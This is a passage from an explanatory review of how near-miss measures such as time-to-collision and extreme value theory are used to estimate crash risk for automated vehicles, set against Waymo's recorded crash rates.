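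Hou and colleagues also simulated mixed traffic. They gave human drivers longer reaction times and errors in estimating how other vehicles were moving, and gave automated vehicles better perception and the ability to cooperate. Safety improved as the share of automated vehicles rose but, as in the simulations described earlier, the researchers had built the automated vehicles' advantages into the model.

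*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticizes TTC for treating risk as the closing of a gap along one line, although avoiding a collision is a two-dimensional problem. It proposes a measure based on the acceleration that road users need to avoid each other. This measure needs no spacing norm, and researchers can compare it with what each vehicle can do. For example, an ordinary automated car can brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a collision, but a shuttle with standing passengers cannot if it is limited to the 2.4 m/s² that the EU assumes. The comparison still has to allow for reaction time, because the required acceleration rises until the vehicle responds.

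## Checking near misses against crash records

If a surrogate safety measure works, vehicles or places with more conflicts should also have more crashes. Salah and colleagues point out that a threshold identifies near misses but does not estimate how likely a crash is. The evidence for a new measure can also be weaker than a comparison with crashes. Singh and colleagues describe such evidence as numerical results that match intuition and common expectations. In human traffic, SSAM's conflict counts predicted crashes less well than traffic volume did. Automated vehicles need a separate comparison with crash records, because their conflicts and how those conflicts end may differ from those of human drivers.

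### Why the human ratio may not carry over

Researchers can compare two vehicles using any measure that ranks them correctly, but they also need a conflict-to-crash ratio to predict the number of crashes. FHWA's ratio of about 20,000 conflicts per crash reflects human reaction times and mistakes.

The ratio can change even if automated vehicles respond exactly as people do, because they may have a different mix of conflicts. Suppose that one in 10,000 following conflicts ends in a crash, but one in 1,000 crossing conflicts does. Over the same distance, a fleet of automated vehicles that keeps long following distances might compare with human drivers like this:

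| | Following conflicts | Crossing conflicts | Crashes | Conflicts per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Automated vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 1,818 |

In this invented example, the automated vehicles have 80% fewer conflicts but only 42% fewer crashes. A researcher who applied human drivers' ratio of crashes to conflicts to the automated vehicles' 20,000 conflicts would predict about four crashes instead of 11. SSAM's ratios for rear-end and crossing traffic differed far more than the human and automated ratios do here. Autoware is a more extreme case, because its scores at Mcity were mostly cautious but its crash rate was high.

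The ratio also depends on the threshold. If a researcher lowers the TTC threshold for automated vehicles from 1.5 to 1.0 s, the number of conflicts falls but the number of crashes stays the same. The ratio measured at 1.5 s then no longer applies, so the researcher has to measure it again.

### Extrapolating from near misses to a crash

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of a crash from the near misses themselves, so it doesn't need a borrowed ratio. Statisticians use it to estimate events more extreme than any in their data, such as the height of a flood that happens once in 500 years. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, credit Songchitruksa and Tarko with pioneering its use in 2006 for estimating crashes.

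The method has five steps:

1. Divide the observations into blocks, such as periods of 20 minutes, and keep only the lowest TTC in each.
2. Put a minus sign in front of each value, so that 1.5 s becomes −1.5. The closest encounters now have the highest values, and a crash is at zero.
3. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution, a curve with three parameters that describes how the highest values in a set of blocks are spread.
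4. Extend the curve to zero and calculate the chance that a block goes beyond it.
5. Add up these chances over all blocks to get the expected number of crashes.

The formula for the fourth step is:

chance of a crash in one block = 1 − exp(−(1 − ξμ ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ))

The location μ shows roughly where the values are centred, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the tail has an end point, and if that point comes before zero, the chance of a crash is zero. The same steps work for PET, where zero means the second road user reaches the shared spot just as the first leaves it.

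Researchers can keep every value beyond a threshold rather than one value per block. This uses more of the data, but the estimate becomes sensitive to the threshold, and several readings from the same encounter are not independent. A study of automated vehicles that used this method would again have to justify its threshold.

Anis and colleagues fitted the distribution to recordings made by Waymo vehicles. In their simplest model for two places in Phoenix, μ is −1.466, σ is 0.813 and ξ is −0.546. The expression in the inner brackets is then about 0.015, and the chance of a crash is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 blocks. The 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.684 to −0.415, and with μ and σ held fixed, its two ends give very different answers:

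| Shape ξ | Chance of a crash per block |
|---|---|
| −0.684 | 0 |
| −0.546 | 0.05% |
| −0.415 | 3.5% |

At −0.546, the tail ends only 0.02 s beyond a crash, so a slightly more negative value would make crashes impossible in the model. The table probably overstates the uncertainty, because the three parameters vary together in a real fit. But it shows why a curve can fit the observed near misses well and still give little information about crashes.

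### Near misses recorded by automated vehicles

Anis and colleagues used recordings collected in 2019 at six places in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated a two-dimensional TTC that assumes constant steering and acceleration, and kept values between 0.1 and 3 s. Each recording lasts only 20 s, too short to divide into the usual blocks of several minutes, so they treated each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block, giving 422 blocks.

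This choice solves the shortage of data but fits the theory poorly, because the theory assumes that each block contains many independent observations. TTC readings a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, and one car can belong to several pairs. In the best-fitting model, the parameters varied between places and with the vehicles' speed and acceleration.

Even the small probability in the Phoenix example is unrealistically high. With 106 pairs at the two places, the model implies 0.05 crashes. If each place was recorded for a single 20-second clip, as the description suggests, that is a crash about every 13 minutes at each place. The study's collision test may partly explain this. It represents each vehicle as a circle, and a circle large enough to cover a car 4.8 m long and 2.1 m wide has a radius of 2.6 m. Two such cars would count as colliding whenever their centres came within 5.2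 m, which happens when they pass in neighbouring lanes.

The Waymo data are anonymous, with no exact dates or places, so Anis and colleagues could not compare their estimates with crash records. They checked the model on near misses instead, using one part of the data to fit it and another to test it. Added up over the six places, the estimated and observed numbers of near misses were:

| Minimum TTC below | Estimated | Observed |
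|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83.3 | 76 |
| 0.7 s | 49.0 | 38 |
| 0.5 s | 22.4 | 15 |
| 0.3 s | 8.8 | 6 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 |

The estimate is 10% too high at 0.9 s and almost 50% too high at 0.5 s. Only two near misses were below 0.2 s, so the last row is weak evidence by itself, but the model becomes less accurate as near misses get closer to a crash, where researchers most need it to be accurate.

The study also includes pairs of human drivers who were near a Waymo vehicle, so its results describe traffic around automated vehicles and cannot show whether the automated vehicles themselves had a lower risk.

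Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied extreme value theory to 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using the Argoverse-2 recordings. They replaced the circles with rectangles and added near misses with kerbs and medians. The rectangles are an improvement, but the method detects a collision between vehicles by checking whether two corners are close together. In a right-angle crash, the front of one car often hits the middle of the other's side, so no two corners need to meet.

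Argoverse-2 was designed to contain more unusual behaviour than ordinary traffic, and Anis and colleagues also removed scenes with little interaction, such as steady driving in one lane. They say their results apply to safety-critical traffic rather than typical driving. They describe the estimated risk as a way to compare places, not as a prediction of observed crashes. The estimated risk is therefore unsuitable for setting a TTC threshold, because a risk-based threshold requires accurate probabilities.

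### When average TTC and a safety estimate disagree

Researchers can also estimate risk from how long vehicles drive without a crash. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle...*, did this for vehicles following one another on German motorways. They recorded each vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, and drew a boundary around the combinations that occurred in crash-free driving. They calculated an upper limit on the chance that a vehicle would leave this region at the next step, with smaller values being better.

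| Vehicle | Distance driven | Average TTC | Upper limit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,276 km | 8.871 s | 0.0057% |
| Trucks | 552 km | 8.951 s | 0.0298% |

The trucks were about five times as dangerous as the cars by the direct estimate, even though the cars were slightly more dangerous by average TTC. Weng and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the usual assumption that a low TTC indicates less safe driving.

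Average TTC is a poor way to compare vehicles. The study capped TTC at 9 s, so the averages mostly reflect moments without danger, and they differ by only 0.08 s. Suppose one driver has a TTC of 8.8 s at each of 100 moments, and another has 9 s at 99 moments and 1 s at the last. The second driver has the higher average, 8.92 s, but is the only one with a conflict. Counting conflicts or comparing the lowest values would avoid this mistake.

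However, the direct estimate does not show that the trucks were more dangerous either. With no crashes in the data, the upper limit depends mainly on the amount of driving. At the study's confidence level of 99.9%, the limit is roughly 6.9 divided by the number of consecutive steps inside the region. The cars' limit corresponds to about 120,000 steps and the trucks' to about 23,000. If the trucks had driven as far as the cars with equally good results, their limit would have been about 0.0050%, slightly lower than the cars'. The two measures disagree largely because the researchers had less data on trucks.

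A simulation in the same study did include crashes. One driver model kept a time gap of only 0.1 s but could brake at 9 m/s², and it drove 5,726 km without a collision. The other kept a gap of 4 s but could brake at only 2 m/s², and it collided. Average TTC ranked the two correctly, since it was lower for the model that collided (8.58 s against 8.84 s). The new estimate rated the model that collided as safer because that model was less likely to leave its usual region. That model, like Autoware, combined long distances with weak braking.

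Weng and colleagues argue more convincingly that a lower TTC indicates less safe driving only if other things are equal, especially the traffic the vehicles drive in. An automated vehicle that stays on slow city streets can have more conflicts than a human driver on a motorway without being more dangerous.

### Waymo's crash record

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, compared the actual crash rates of Waymo vehicles and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

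The difference varied between cities:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could be from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. San Francisco has enough crashes to suggest a real but smaller advantage. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result. If Waymo's vehicles had crashed at the local human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes, three times the actual number.

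Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is difficult because companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often report nothing. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make a minor bump costly. They also counted doubtful cases as crashes, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

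The answer depends heavily on that judgement:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | +83% |
| Certainly or possibly reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | −68% |
| Certainly reportable to police | 25 | 0.50 | −88% |

The comparison in the first row is unfair because the human figure leaves out most minor contacts. But it shows that crash counts, like TTC, need a threshold, and that with either measure, applying different thresholds to automated vehicles and human drivers can reverse the result.

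Teoh and colleagues could not match the driving conditions exactly. They excluded motorways, where Waymo's driverless vehicles did not yet operate, but the human data for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. They could not separate the miles by time of day, speed limit or weather. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not mean that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of the 64 vehicles were empty, so there were fewer people to be hurt. The results do not apply to other companies' vehicles.

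Crash types are more informative for choosing thresholds. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo vehicles hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo vehicles from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's advantage was therefore much larger when its own vehicle had to react than when the driver behind did. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is slightly above the human rate but too few to draw a conclusion.

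### Crashes and conflicts in the same fleet

Teoh and colleagues counted crashes but not conflicts, so their study cannot show whether TTC or PET would have predicted Waymo's 68% lower crash rate. At that crash rate, Waymo vehicles would have about 3.2 times as many conflicts per crash as human drivers if both had the same number of conflicts per mile. If Waymo's conflict rate were also 68% lower, the number of conflicts per crash would be the same for both.

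Hu and colleagues' car-following results can be roughly compared with crash records. They found no TTC values below 2 s when a Waymo vehicle followed a human driver, which fits the very low rate at which Waymo vehicles hit the car ahead. Such values were most common when human drivers followed a Waymo vehicle, but the crash data do not show that other cars hit Waymo vehicles from behind unusually often. The low values behind Waymo vehicles may have been false alarms. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies cover different years and software, and Hu and colleagues counted moments rather than separate encounters.

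The public recordings are far too short for a direct test. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a Waymo vehicle averages one crash every 780,000 miles or so. The 570 hours of recordings that Rahmani and colleagues used would cover about 14,000 miles at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), and the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.02. Waymo could run the test by counting conflicts over all its driverless miles, with the same formula and threshold in every city. It would also need conflict counts for human drivers on the same streets, which its vehicles' sensors could partly provide.

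Comparing cities is one way to check the result. If conflicts predict crashes, Waymo's advantage over local drivers in conflicts per mile should be clearly larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco. Comparing fleets would be a stronger test, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 comparable driverless crashes, but its mileage was not available.
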